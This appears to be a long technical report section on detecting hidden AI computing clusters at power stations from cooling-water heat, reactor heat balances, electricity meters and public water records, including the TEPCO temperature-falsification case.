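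*Uncertainty analysis of a combined cycle's circulating water flow rate calculation* (1995) describes a sound way to test a cooling tower, but the flow is calculated from the condenser's heat and the water's temperature rise. It can't independently check that heat, because multiplying the flow by the same temperature rise just gives back the heat the engineers started with. A verifier needs to ask how the operator arrived at the flow as well as how accurate it is.

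### How well operators measure reactor power

Operators measure a reactor's heat output more accurately than the heat in its cooling water. They calculate the output from how much water enters the steam generators and how much energy each kilogram gains as it turns to steam. At Diablo Canyon, 1,887 kilograms of water per second gain 1.819 megajoules each, which gives 3,433 MW. Small corrections, mainly for heat added by the pumps, reduce this to 3,421 MW.

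Operators have a financial reason to measure reactor power accurately. American safety rules traditionally made them allow for a 2 per cent error in that measurement, which in effect cut the output they could sell by 2 per cent. Physicists who study antineutrinos, particles that reactors emit in proportion to their power, also need accurate figures, and much of the public evidence comes from their papers.

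| Reactor | Published uncertainty | One standard deviation at 3,000 MW thermal (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Brokdorf, Germany | 2.3% (one standard deviation) | 69 MW |
| Diablo Canyon, United States | Up to 0.7% (one standard deviation) | Up to 21 MW |
| Chooz, France | 0.5% (one standard deviation) | 15 MW |
| French N4 design | 0.40% (95% confidence) | 6 MW |
| Davis-Besse, United States | 0.369% | 6–11 MW |
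| Daya Bay, China | Below 0.25% | Below 8 MW |

The Brokdorf figure is from *Neutron-induced background in the CONUS experiment* (2019), the Chooz figure from *Reactor electron antineutrino disappearance in the Double Chooz experiment* (2012) and the Daya Bay figure from *Improved Measurement of the Reactor Antineutrino Flux and Spectrum at Daya Bay* (2016). The Davis-Besse figure is from an engineering calculation that the NRC published. Its range in the last column allows for either confidence level.

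*Determining Reactor Neutrino Flux* (2011) gives the figure for the N4 design, which the Chooz reactors also use. The two published errors for this type of reactor differ by a factor of 2.5 when put on the same scale, so a verifier shouldn't rely much on the second digit of any of these numbers.

Measuring the water flow is usually the largest source of error. Brokdorf uses a venturi meter, which measures flow by the pressure drop in a narrowed pipe. Djurcic and colleagues give such meters a random error of 1.4 per cent and a bias of 0.6 per cent. With one meter on each of four steam generators, the random error would halve to 0.7 per cent but the bias would remain, so the total would fall only from 1.5 to 0.9 per cent.

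Deposits in a venturi meter can also make it read up to 3 per cent too high within months or years, so the reactor produces less heat than the operator thinks. At an indicated 3,000 MW thermal, the reactor would actually produce about 2,910 MW and the station would send out about 970 MW of electricity, 30 MW less than expected. Measuring the heat carried by the cooling water can distinguish deposits from a cluster, because deposits would lower that heat by about 60 MW and a cluster would raise it.

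Ultrasonic meters aren't affected by such deposits, but they can have other biases. In January 2004, American regulators approved an increase in Fort Calhoun's licensed power from 1,500 to 1,524 MW thermal because of a new ultrasonic meter. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the operator then learned the meter might be inaccurate, and gave up the increase that May before using it.

The steam-side heat balance is more accurate than the continuous power monitor. According to *Determining Reactor Neutrino Flux*, operators use the heat balance about once a week to recalibrate a second measurement, which they use daily to recalibrate the faster, continuous monitor. Daya Bay keeps that monitor within 1.5 per cent of full power, or 45 MW on a 3,000 MW reactor. A verifier should therefore ask for the steam-side results.

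### The smallest load a verifier could detect

If the heat balance has an uncertainty of 30 MW, a cluster has to produce more than 30 MW of heat for a verifier to detect it reliably. If the verifier raises an alarm whenever a discrepancy exceeds 1.65 standard deviations, about 5 per cent of plants without a hidden cluster will set it off. A cluster has to cause a discrepancy of 3.3 standard deviations to set it off 95 per cent of the time.

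The table gives results calculated by applying this rule to a station of 1,000 MW electric. The calculations treat each instrument error as one standard deviation, so if an error is actually a 95 per cent limit, the detectable load is smaller. The rows for cooling water assume that the verifier knows reactor power to 0.5 per cent. The rows for electricity assume meters accurate to 0.2 per cent and, for exports, that turbine performance can be predicted to 1 per cent after correction for water temperature.

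| Test | Smallest detectable cluster | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in the water: flow to 5%, temperature rise to 0.2 °C | About 375 MW | 190,000–375,000 |
| Heat in the water: flow to 1%, temperature rise to 0.1 °C | About 110 MW | 55,000–110,000 |
| Exports compared with reactor power known to 2.3% | About 83 MW | 42,000–83,000 |
| Exports compared with reactor power known to 0.5% | About 37 MW | 19,000–37,000 |
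| Generator meter compared with export meter, station's own use known to 5 MW | About 19 MW | 10,000–19,000 |
| Coal-fired station: heat rate known to 5% | About 140 MW | 70,000–140,000 |
| Coal-fired station: heat rate known to 2–2.5% | About 60–75 MW | 30,000–75,000 |

At a station of this size, a 100 MW cluster would be barely detectable from measurements of the water, even with good instruments, but easy to detect from the electricity accounts. None of the tests in the table would detect a 10 MW cluster. To find one, the verifier would need separate meters on the station's own equipment, so that its normal electricity use is measured rather than estimated.

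The electricity and heat-rate tests apply only to a cluster behind the meter. A cluster on its own grid line would not change their results, so the verifier would have to rely on the import meter or measurements of the discharge water.

Smaller plants are easier to check because the absolute errors shrink with the plant's heat output. The 400 MW gas-fired station described earlier puts about 280 MW of heat into its water, so the same two sets of water instruments would detect clusters as small as about 50 MW and 13 MW respectively, before counting errors in the fuel figure. Larger stations are harder to check because errors add up across reactors. Compared with a single reactor, a site with four has twice the total error if the errors are unrelated, and four times if all four share the same error, such as a bias in one make of flow meter.

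A 5 per cent false-alarm rate across the 1,122 American stations that Harris and Diehl modelled would produce about 56 false alarms in every round of checks. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to a request for more data, but not if each one leads to an inspection.

### What false entries would have to match

Suppose the operator of the 3,000 MW reactor has a 100 MW cluster behind the meter and reports exports of 1,000 MW instead of 900 MW. The grid company's meter would show 900 MW, and the water would carry 100 MW more heat than the reported figures imply.

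If the operator instead reports the true exports and understates reactor power as 2,700 MW, the efficiency looks normal. The water should then carry 1,800 MW but carries 2,100 MW, so the residual grows to 300 MW. Even the poorer set of water instruments would probably detect that. The reactor would also use more fuel than declared and emit more antineutrinos. Djurcic and colleagues note that earlier experiments estimated the error in their predicted antineutrino signals at 2 to 3 per cent. They also note that researchers were exploring the use of detectors close to reactors to check for plutonium diversion. A detector with close to that accuracy could expose a 10 per cent understatement of power without relying on the operator's instruments.

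An operator might also report heat and exports truthfully and blame a worn turbine for the low exports. The overall heat balance would then add up, so measuring the total heat in the water more accurately wouldn't reveal the cluster. But a worn turbine would send 2,100 MW of heat through the condenser, while a plant with a separately cooled cluster would send only 2,000 MW. The generator's own meter would also read 1,000 MW with the cluster, rather than the 900 MW expected from a worn turbine.

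At a coal-fired station, false fuel figures would have to match the coal deliveries, the stockpile and the stack emissions. Supplying 100 MW of electricity at 40 per cent efficiency takes 250 MW of heat from fuel, or about 860 tonnes of coal a day at 25 megajoules per kilogram.

These contradictions are most useful when different parties keep the records. A state that controlled the station, the grid company and the regulator could make all the records agree. The verifier would then need independent measurements. If those covered only the cooling water, the smallest detectable cluster at the 1,000 MW station would rise back to about 110 MW, even with good instruments.

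## What happens when the host plant slows down or stops?

The calculations so far assume a station running at full output. Real plants slow down at night and stop for weeks at a time, while a cluster needs about the same power throughout a training run. When the host produces less heat, the cluster's heat makes up a larger share of the total discharge.

### Steady computers, unsteady hosts

A large training run keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) likens it to a "relatively firm industrial load" on an hourly scale. Its power fluctuates about once a second as each training step alternates between computing and communication (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*), but an hourly record of water temperature averages out these swings.

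Heat output varies more in clusters that answer users' requests, because people use them less at night and at weekends. The simulations in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) show clear daily and weekly patterns at average utilisation of 20 to 60 per cent, but these patterns fade as the servers get busier. Near-constant heat is therefore a good assumption for training and a fair one for any busy cluster.

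A host plant's output varies. Its capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. American nuclear plants averaged 91.1 per cent in 2025, ranging from 81.0 per cent in October to 99.2 per cent in December, and geothermal plants averaged 65.9 per cent. These figures come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) table *Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels*. CleanTechnica's *Renewables Provide More Than 30% of US Electricity* (2026) quotes EIA figures of 58.4 per cent for gas and 48.7 per cent for coal. *Built to peak* (Qin, Shearer and Schaepe, 2026) gives an average of about 51 per cent for China's coal-fired plants over the past decade.

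A capacity factor doesn't show how a plant lost its output. American reactors mostly run at full power between stops, whereas French ones follow demand. A French reactor can go from full power to 20 per cent in about 30 minutes, according to *Etude sur la modulation* (2026) by EDF, the French operator. The fleet now cuts its output twice a day, at night and between 11:00 and 17:00, when solar output is highest. EDF held back 33 million MWh this way in 2025 and expects to hold back 42.5 million in 2028.

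American reactors also stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months, according to the EIA, usually in spring or autumn. The 22 refuelling outages of autumn 2025 lasted 36.4 days on average, and the longest, at Surry 1 in Virginia, lasted 78 (NukeWorker's *Fall 2025 recap*). Another 38 outages that season were unplanned and averaged about four and a half days.

### From 5 per cent of the heat to most of it

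A reactor keeps giving off heat after it stops because its fission products keep decaying. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) puts this decay heat at 6 to 7 per cent of reactor power, or 180 to 210 MW for a reactor of 3,000 MW thermal. It falls quickly, to about 2 per cent within an hour of shutdown and 1 per cent within a day, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. The Way–Wigner formula, a textbook approximation, gives about 0.2 per cent after ten days.

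The table applies these percentages to the 3,000 MW reactor from the heat-balance example, with a 100 MW cluster that keeps running. All values are calculated. The outage rows include an assumed 10 MW of heat from pumps, ventilation and other equipment.

| State of the station | Host's own heat | Total with the cluster | Cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full output | 2,000 MW thermal | 2,100 MW thermal | 5% |
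| Half output | About 1,000 MW thermal | About 1,100 MW thermal | 9% |
| One hour after shutdown | 70 MW thermal | 170 MW thermal | 59% |
| One day after shutdown | 40 MW thermal | 140 MW thermal | 71% |
| Ten days after shutdown | 16 MW thermal | 116 MW thermal | 86% |

Half output is common enough to matter. In mid-February 2026, the NRC listed Prairie Island 2 in Minnesota as holding at 50 per cent for maintenance. But outages make the cluster's heat much easier to detect, partly because a stopped turbine has no steam to condense and the operator can switch off the main cooling pumps. If only the 5 cubic metres per second that cool auxiliary equipment kept flowing, the host's own 16 MW would warm that water by 0.8 °C ten days after shutdown. With the cluster, the rise would be 5.6 °C.

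Even mediocre instruments would be good enough once the main pumps are off. At full output, a verifier who knew the flow to within 5 per cent and the temperature rise to within 0.2 °C could detect only clusters of about 375 MW or more. With the same instruments on the auxiliary flow, and an uncertainty of 5 MW in the host's own heat, the smallest detectable cluster would be about 22 MW. If all the main pumps kept running, however, 100 MW would warm the outflow by only half a degree, so the verifier also needs to know which pumps ran and why.

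When the generator at a single-reactor station stops, a cluster behind the meter also loses its electricity supply and has to import 100 MW or shut down. After an unplanned stop, the import meter would show a sudden rise just as the station's exports fell to zero. The operator may also need to drain the cooling circuit for repairs, which would leave a cluster on that circuit without cooling.

Coal- and gas-fired stations have no decay heat, so once their boilers have cooled, even a 10 MW cluster could account for much of the remaining heat. These stations also stop more often than reactors. EDF's combined-cycle gas plants started and stopped twice as often in 2025 as in previous years.

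#### Stations with several units

A station with several reactors rarely stops altogether. When LaSalle 1 in Illinois went down for refuelling in February 2026, LaSalle 2 stayed at full power. At a two-reactor station of this kind, a 100 MW cluster would account for about 2.4 per cent of the total heat with both reactors running and about 5 per cent with one stopped. An outage would therefore make the cluster no easier for a verifier to detect than it would be at a single-reactor station running normally. The running reactor could also keep powering the cluster.

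If each reactor were off 9 per cent of the time and outages were unrelated, two reactors would be off together for about three days a year and four for about half an hour. Staggered refuelling would reduce the overlap further. Both reactors at the French Chooz plant have nevertheless been off at the same time, and *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) relies on those periods. During long stops, the neutrino signal from the spent-fuel pools became comparable to that from the fuel in the reactors, so the verifier's account of decay heat needs to include the pools too.

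If each reactor has its own cooling circuit, a verifier can avoid most of this problem by measuring the circuits separately. A cluster connected to the stopped reactor's circuit would then be as easy to detect as one at a single-reactor station.

### The intercept test

Part-load running is useful even if the plant never stops. The verifier plots the heat in the discharge against the electricity generated, with one point for each day or hour, and fits a straight line:

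heat = intercept + slope × generation

When discharged heat is plotted against electrical output, the slope of the line is the extra heat from each extra megawatt. The intercept, where the line would meet zero output, is the heat that doesn't depend on output. A cluster running at constant power adds the same heat at every output, so it raises the intercept and leaves the slope unchanged.

The data below are invented to show the method. They describe a power station with 1,000 MW of electric output before and after someone adds a 100 MW cluster. Most readings scatter by 10 to 30 MW.

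| Generation (MW electric) | Heat before (MW thermal, invented) | Heat after (MW thermal, invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 540 | 610 |
| 400 | 860 | 1,020 |
| 600 | 1,270 | 1,340 |
| 800 | 1,620 | 1,750 |
| 1,000 | 2,010 | 2,100 |
| **Fitted slope** | 1.85 | 1.86 |
| **Fitted intercept** | 150 | 251 |

The slope hardly changes and the intercept rises by 101 MW. With only five readings in each period, the standard error of that rise is about 35 MW, so the evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. A hundred readings in each period, with the same scatter and spread, would reduce the error to about 8 MW.

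Generation here means output at the generator's terminals. If the verifier has only export figures, a cluster behind the meter raises the intercept by 285 MW, which is the cluster's own 100 MW of heat plus the 185 MW of waste heat from generating its electricity.

#### Why the intercept isn't zero

Even without a cluster, the line in the example shows 150 MW of heat at zero generation. A real plant's line would also have a positive intercept, because a turbine needs some steam just to keep spinning, and pumps and other equipment use nearly the same power whatever the output. For the same reasons, efficiency usually falls at part load, so half the electricity comes with more than half the heat. The true relationship may also curve a little, which would make the intercept of a straight line slightly wrong.

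An intercept of 250 MW is therefore not enough to show that a plant has a cluster, since a less efficient turbine at low load could produce the same value. The verifier needs baseline records from the same plant when it had no cluster. The fit should exclude outage readings, because a stopped turbine needs no steam and the heat drops well below the line.

#### What can fool the test

Flow errors that would spoil a heat balance have little effect on this test. A constant bias of 5 per cent would only turn a 100 MW shift into 105 MW. Thermometer drift matters more. If the intake and outflow thermometers drift by 0.2 °C relative to each other between periods, the apparent heat changes by 42 MW at full flow, which moves the line as a small cluster would. A worn turbine mostly tilts the line, because it wastes more heat at high output. Warm cooling water also reduces efficiency, so the verifier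 should compare periods from the same season.

The test also requires the host to vary its output. If the five readings in the first period all lay between 900 and 1,000 MW, the standard error of that period's intercept would be about 280 MW instead of 24. The test suits French reactors and most coal- and gas-fired stations, but not the typical American reactor, which serves constant demand, as Peterson (2026) notes in *Nuclear plants reported few outages*. At such a plant, the verifier can still compare the heat at the same output before and after, but can't tell whether the line's intercept or its slope has increased, so a worn turbine could again explain the extra heat.

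### A cluster that slows down with its host

Computers can reduce their load faster than any power station can. Large training clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in fractions of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Pausing a training run mainly delays it. Little work is lost, because training software regularly saves the state of the model so that it can recover from failures (*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers*, 2026).

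The computing time lost depends on the host. At an American reactor, a cluster that stopped only for refuelling would lose 5 to 7 per cent of its computing. A cluster that varied its power in step with generation would need about 110 days to do 100 days' worth of training at an average American nuclear plant, 171 days at a gas-fired plant and 205 at a coal-fired one. At a French reactor, a cluster that followed the dips in demand would lose about 6 per cent in addition to its losses during outages, since the 33 million MWh that EDF held back is about 6 per cent of what a 63,000 MW fleet could produce in a year.

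A cluster that shuts down whenever its host does would lose a tolerable amount of computing time at a reactor, but a lot at a coal-fired station. A run of several months may even fit between two refuelling outages. So finding no extra heat in the discharge during an outage is weak evidence that a nuclear station has no cluster.

Pausing the software during an outage would not remove all of the cluster's heat. Mughees and colleagues put idle power at 20 to 25 per cent of full power, so an idling 100 MW cluster would still give off 20 to 25 MW. That is more than the 16 MW the reactor itself would give off ten days into an outage. The servers would have to be switched off to remove that heat.

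If the cluster stops during outages but runs steadily the rest of the time, the intercept still rises. If the cluster instead always uses 10 per cent of the electricity generated, the intercept stays at 150 MW and the slope rises from 1.85 to 1.95. This change looks like the effect of a worn turbine or a flow meter that has started to read 5 per cent high. The verifier should therefore investigate changes in slope as well, starting with the difference between the readings of the generator's meter and the export meter.

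### A cluster older than the records

A cluster that was already running when the records began is part of the baseline, so the intercept doesn't move. The violator gives up no computing time this way. The plant also can't serve as its own standard of comparison, which is the main advantage of the intercept test. The verifier could compare it with a sister plant of the same design, but two such plants may differ by tens of megawatts because of wear and equipment.

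The verifier could use old records to rebuild a baseline from before any cluster of modern AI chips existed. The EIA publishes the daily status of American reactors back to January 2007, fifteen years before Nvidia introduced the H100. The verifier would also need the station's water temperatures and flows from the same years, if the station kept them.

New plants have no operating history. China brought 78,000 MW of coal-fired capacity into service in 2025, including 52 units of 1,000 MW or more, according to Qin and colleagues. If a cluster were built together with a new unit, the unit's records could include the cluster's heat from the first day. A verifier would therefore want a supervised test at several output levels before normal operation begins, with every large electrical load on site identified.

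Outages are especially useful when there is no baseline, because the expected heat during an outage can be calculated from the physics of decay and a list of running equipment. A reading of 116 MW where 16 MW is expected needs explaining, however long it has been going on. Later changes would also show. For example, if the owner doubled an old 100 MW cluster, the intercept would rise by 100 MW.

### Hosts on cooling lakes

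A lake stores heat, so its temperature responds slowly when the plant slows down. A rough measure of the delay is:

response time = density × specific heat × depth ÷ heat loss per degree

With the summer heat loss of 23 watts per square metre per degree used earlier, a lake's response time is about 8 days if it averages 4 metres deep and about 21 days if it averages 10 metres. The response time is how long the lake takes to complete about 63 per cent of its change to a new temperature.

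A six-hour dip in output would barely affect either lake, so lake temperatures are useless for an intercept test based on daily load changes. A refuelling outage is long enough for the test to work. Suppose a plant has been putting 350 MW into a lake the size of Midland's, averaging 4 metres deep, and then stops for 28 days. The lake would start about 4 °C above its natural temperature and end less than 0.2 °C above it. With a 100 MW cluster still running, it would settle about 1.2 °C higher. The verifier would need to know the natural temperature to within a few tenths of a degree, perhaps from a similar lake nearby, and a week of unusual weather could spoil the comparison.

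A verifier with instruments at the plant doesn't have to wait for the lake to cool. They can calculate how much heat the plant is currently adding from the flow and the difference between the intake and outflow temperatures, because any warmth left in the lake raises both temperatures. Stored heat therefore helps hide a cluster mainly from a verifier who has to observe the lake from outside.

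## What temperature and flow records exist, and how far can they be trusted?

The tests in the last two sections require a plant's cooling-water flow and its intake and outflow temperatures. Many operators already record these for regulators and statisticians, but most public figures are monthly averages, and many are estimates. A verifier could use the public figures to choose plants for a closer look, but not to rule out a 100 MW cluster.

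### The American forms

The most complete public source in the United States is Form EIA-923, on which power plants report their operations to the Energy Information Administration. According to EIA's instructions, steam plants of 100 MW or more must report the following for each cooling system and each month:

- the average and maximum water temperature at the intake and at the discharge, to the nearest whole degree Fahrenheit;
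- the average flow of water withdrawn, discharged and consumed;
- how they arrived at the flows and the temperatures.

A second form, EIA-860, covers equipment. Its fields include the water source, the receiving river or lake, the intake depth and the design flow, according to Catalyst Cooperative, which republishes federal energy data.

Operators report the discharge temperature at the point where the water enters the river, lake or sea. If they measure it there, the reading includes any heat added after the condenser. But rounding to whole degrees Fahrenheit hides small changes. The intake and discharge temperatures can each be off by up to 0.28 °C, so the rise between them can be off by up to 0.56 °C, or 116 MW thermal at the example station. The typical rounding error is about 47 MW in one month and about 14 MW in a yearly average.

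Monthly averages can cause a larger error when output varies. Suppose the example station runs at full power for the first half of a month, then stops generating but keeps half its pumps running, with no temperature rise. It discharges an average of 1,045 MW of heat over the month. Multiplying the month's average flow (37.5 cubic metres per second) by its average rise (5 °C) gives 784 MW, which is 261 MW too low.

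Many entries are estimates or permitted values rather than measurements. Operators may estimate flow from pump capacity and running time, from the electricity generated or from the plant's design, and may calculate the discharge temperature from the intake temperature. For either, they can also choose "Permitted value, not measured". Such entries would not show a cluster's heat.

*An Operationally Plausible Thermoelectric Power Plant Water Use Dataset* (Sjöstedt, Rushforth and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaned version of the federal records for 2014 to 2024. The raw data contained duplicates, inconsistencies and implausible values. For 47 per cent of the entries in the cleaned dataset, there is no record of how the operator obtained the temperatures. The cleaned version is better for most research, but a verifier should also keep the raw data, because the cleaning removes records whose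 water use doesn't fit the plant's electricity generation, and some of those could be signs of a hidden cluster.

The forms also leave gaps:

- **Timing.** Plants file the cooling data once a year, after the year has ended. A training run of several months could finish before anyone outside the plant saw the figures.
- **Cooling towers.** The reported withdrawal is only the make-up water, so the form doesn't show the flow through the condenser or the tower's range.
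- **Off-grid plants.** A power station with no grid connection doesn't have to file, even if it supplies a large data centre.
- **Other hosts.** Smelters and refineries without large steam generators don't report cooling data, and the instructions don't list geothermal plants among those that must.

EIA's online system flags unusual entries, but an operator can keep a flagged figure by adding an explanation, which EIA staff then review. Operators can also revise past data. A verifier could see what had changed by comparing dated copies of the files.

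### Water permits

Permits under the Clean Water Act cover more kinds of host. Any American power station, refinery or factory that discharges cooling water directly into a river, lake or the sea needs one. The permit states what the holder must measure and how often. The holder sends the results to the regulator in discharge monitoring reports, each usually covering a month. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes much of this information online.

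The reports are meant to show whether a plant has stayed within its permit limits. If a permit limits only the maximum temperature, the report may contain little else. Calculating the discharged heat also requires the flow and intake temperature at the same moment.

Section 316(a) of the Act lets a regulator relax a limit on heat if the plant's owner shows that the looser limit would still protect a balanced native population of fish, shellfish and other wildlife. This variance can leave more room for a cluster's heat, but owners often support their applications with temperature surveys and models of the thermal plume, which could give a verifier a detailed baseline for the period they cover. The variance expires with the permit, normally after five years, and the owner has to justify it again to renew it.

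### France's river limits

French regulators limit how much each riverside nuclear station may warm its river. A 2025 note from the French nuclear safety authority (ASNR), *Rejets thermiques des centrales nucléaires pendant les périodes estivales*, gives the limits for four stations. These limits apply after the discharge has mixed with the river.

| Station | Ordinary summer limits (warming; downstream temperature) | Limits when the grid needs the station |
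|---|---|---|
| Bugey | 5 °C; 26 °C | 1 °C; 27 °C |
| Saint-Alban | 3 °C; 28 °C | No warming limit listed; 29 °C |
| Tricastin | 4 or 6 °C, depending on canal flow; 28 °C | 3 °C; 29 °C |
| Golfech | 1.25 °C; 28 °C | 1.25 °C; 30 °C |

If a station is about to exceed its ordinary limits, EDF has to reduce output or stop reactors. In July 2023, Euronews (2023) reported that hot weather was likely to halve the power available from Bugey and Saint-Alban. In July 2026, EDF stopped one reactor each at Golfech, Bugey and Chooz and reduced output at several others because of a heat wave (Flin, 2026).

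These cuts are weak evidence of extra heat because they have many other causes. FNME-CGT (2026), a French energy union, attributes that summer's stoppages at Chooz and Cattenom to low river flow. At Gravelines, on the coast, jellyfish in the cooling circuits stopped three reactors.

The limits can also change when electricity is short. ASNR relaxed them in the summer of 2022, and four stations used the temporary limits for a combined 24 days. ASNR's inspections found no breaches. Its *Décision nº 2026-DC-052* (2026) allowed two reactors at Bugey to keep running in July 2026 as long as the grid operator needed them and they warmed the Rhône by no more than 1 °C on a daily average.

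A 1 °C limit on warming leaves plenty of room for a cluster's heat in a large river, because the river dilutes it. At a flow of 300 cubic metres per second, which ASNR used as a threshold for Bugey in 2022, warming the Rhône by 1 °C takes 1,254 MW of heat, so a 100 MW cluster would warm it by 0.08 °C. The two Bugey reactors have cooling towers and normally warm the river by only a few tenths of a degree, so the combined warming would stay well under the limit. If the cluster also used the towers, most of its heat would go into the air and the river would warm even less.

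Compliance with the 1 °C limit depends on a calculated temperature rise. If EDF calculates it from the reactors' declared output, the result would leave out a cluster's heat. But ASNR also required EDF to report the temperatures observed downstream every day, which would include that heat.

France publishes more about its reactors' electricity output than about the heat they discharge. EDF (2025) published a notice in August 2025 warning that the temperature of the Rhône could restrict production at Saint-Alban, and updated it as the forecast changed. Energethique (2026) lists monthly production for each French reactor. A verifier could compare these records with river temperatures to see whether a plant's warming of the river falls by the expected amount when a reactor stops.

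### China

Public access is much worse elsewhere. The World Resources Institute's *A Methodology to Estimate Water Demand for Thermal Power Plants* notes that many countries don't require power plants to disclose their water use. A limited search up to December 2026 found no public record of cooling-water flow and temperature at individual Chinese plants. Chinese operators and regulators may well keep such records, but an agreement would probably have to require China to share them.

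As a substitute for records, WRI identifies a plant's fuel and type of cooling from satellite images and then applies typical rates of water use. In a test on 200 American plants, the method was 69 per cent precise in estimating water demand. It can help fill a gap in a national inventory, but it can't find a cluster, because two identical power stations would get the same estimate even if one had 100 MW of computers on its cooling circuit.

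### Checking reported water use against physics

Analysts can use the US Geological Survey's models to test whether an operator's water figures are possible. The models use the estimates of condenser heat described earlier to calculate how much water it takes to remove that heat. For once-through cooling, they divide the heat by the water's temperature rise to get the flow. For cooling towers, they estimate evaporation from the weather and add the water that the operator drains off.

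This can expose a wrong figure. If the example station's operator reported half the true flow, that reported flow would have to warm by 20 °C to carry the heat away, but the temperature record would show a rise of only 10 °C.

Diehl and Harris (2014) applied the models to 1,290 plants for 2010. Total withdrawals reported to EIA were about 24 per cent higher than the modelled total, and reported consumption was about 8 per cent lower. Plants that failed to report a physically plausible figure for withdrawal, consumption or both generated most of the electricity, though they were not necessarily most of the plants. These records are therefore poorly suited to detecting a 5 per cent change.

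Some of the gap in withdrawals arises because plants pump water when they aren't generating, while the models count only the water needed to condense steam. In their later study of 1,122 plants, Harris and Diehl cite an estimate that 32 per cent of water withdrawals happen when a plant isn't generating, mostly at plants that must be ready to start when needed. A verifier therefore can't treat unexplained pumping as a sign of a cluster, though pumps that run through a long outage would be worth asking about.

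USGS's *Thermoelectric-power water use reanalysis for the 2008-2020 period* gives monthly estimates of each plant's water use, with upper and lower plausible limits. These limits help identify odd reports, but the models aren't fully independent of the operators. The fuel and generation figures come from the same EIA forms, according to USGS's *Thermoelectric Power Water-Use Model*, so an operator who falsified both fuel and water use consistently could stay within the limits.

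Geothermal plants weren't in the 2015 study because their temperatures, steam content and designs vary too much for the available data to describe. A verifier would need readings from the wells to check a geothermal plant the same way.

### A worked example from Japan

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear station on Japan's west coast has unusually detailed public records, mainly because its owner, TEPCO, had to explain why it had falsified some of them. TEPCO's *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所1・4号機復水器出口海水温度データ改ざんに関する原因および再発防止対策* (2007), its report on the altered seawater temperatures, includes an assessment by a Niigata prefectural committee that gives a flow of 78 cubic metres per second for each of units 1 to 5. The design temperature rise is 7 °C. At 4.0 MW per cubic metre per second per degree for seawater, one unit's discharged heat is therefore:

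78 × 7 × 4.0 = 2,184 MW thermal

This closely matches the reactor's design. Each of these units produces 3,293 MW of heat and converts 1,100 MW of it into electricity, leaving 2,193 MW of waste heat.

A 100 MW cluster would increase the temperature rise from 7.00 to 7.32 °C. Detecting that 0.32 °C difference depends on the quality of the records. The calculated figures below use the same alarm rule as the heat-balance tests.

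| Quality of the record | Error in the heat | Smallest detectable cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Flow to 2%, temperature rise to 0.2 °C | 76 MW | About 250 MW |
| Flow to 5%, temperature rise to 0.2 °C | 126 MW | About 415 MW |
| Flow to 5%, one month's temperatures in whole degrees Fahrenheit | 144 MW | About 475 MW |

The 5 per cent rows are probably more realistic than the first, because TEPCO told regulators that it couldn't measure the circulating flow accurately. A 100 MW cluster would go undetected even with the accuracy assumed in the best row.

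Unit 1 also shows how a verifier could raise a false alarm. From 1989, its temperature rise sometimes went above 7 °C. TEPCO's engineers thought the flow had fallen because newer reactors had raised the water level at the outfall and marine life was growing in the discharge channel. If the flow fell by 4 per cent, the same heat would warm the water by 7.3 °C. A verifier who still assumed 78 cubic metres per second would calculate 94 MW of extra heat that didn't exist.

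### How TEPCO altered the temperatures

TEPCO hid a temperature change about as large as a 100 MW cluster would cause. Each unit had six thermometers before the condenser and twelve after it, and a computer averaged each group. In November 1994, engineers programmed the computer at unit 1 to subtract 0.3 °C from the outlet average. In February 2002, they subtracted 0.5 °C at unit 4. At the nominal flow, these subtractions were equivalent to 94 MW and 156 MW of heat.

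According to TEPCO, going slightly over 7 °C at one unit broke no law or safety agreement. The engineers wanted to avoid explaining the figure to a government inspector at the station, which would have been difficult without a good flow measurement. They chose 0.3 °C at unit 1 because it was within the instruments' margin of error.

The correction at unit 1 lasted twelve years, and several chances to find it were missed. Another department, unaware of the change, started copying the altered temperatures into its annual report to the prefecture. After a scandal in 2002, TEPCO reviewed its records and later its instruments, but not the computers that processed the readings. The prefecture and TEPCO also surveyed the sea, where the warm water reached up to 14.3 kilometres from the outfall in the 2005 financial year. The prefectural committee saw nothing unusual in the results.

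The case came to light in November 2006, when an employee remembered the correction after news of a similar case at another company's power station. TEPCO then checked the design documents for its other nuclear stations and announced that they had no such problem. The next day, the manufacturer of the computer at Fukushima Daiichi 1 told TEPCO that it had found an undocumented correction in the program. TEPCO's report on that reactor, *福島第一原子力発電所1号機におけるデータ改ざんに関する事実関係、根本的な原因および再発防止対策について* (2007), dates one change to November 1985, when staff raised the intake reading by 1.2 °C.

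Nuke Info Tokyo's *Not Again*, an article from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, lists three companies besides TEPCO whose nuclear plants had similar cases. TEPCO staff had also altered records of reactor power, which are normally much more accurate than those of cooling water. When thermal output at Fukushima Daiichi exceeded its limit by 0.1 per cent five times between 1991 and 1998, workers entered lower figures, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco admits further data falsification*.

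These operators did this to avoid awkward questions, so a government hiding a cluster could certainly do the same. The official turbine tests at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa used the thermometers' raw readings, which nobody had altered, and comparing those with the computer's averages would have revealed the correction immediately. A verifier should therefore ask for the raw readings and the program that processes them, and not rely on the design documents.

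### Records that could contradict a false report

A false temperature record is easier to expose if someone else holds information about the same plant. Three kinds of record are especially useful.

**River gauges.** Harris and Diehl found 1,328 American river gauges with usable monthly water temperatures for 2015, 864 of them with a complete year. A verifier can use one gauge upstream and another downstream to estimate the heat that entered the river between them. This works best on small rivers. Once fully mixed, 100 MW of heat warms a river flowing at 50 cubic metres per second by 0.48 °C, but one flowing at 1,000 cubic metres per second by only 0.02 °C. Gauges can also be wrong. Harris and Diehl left 305 gauges and power plants out of their water-temperature analysis because quality checks flagged their temperatures as suspicious.

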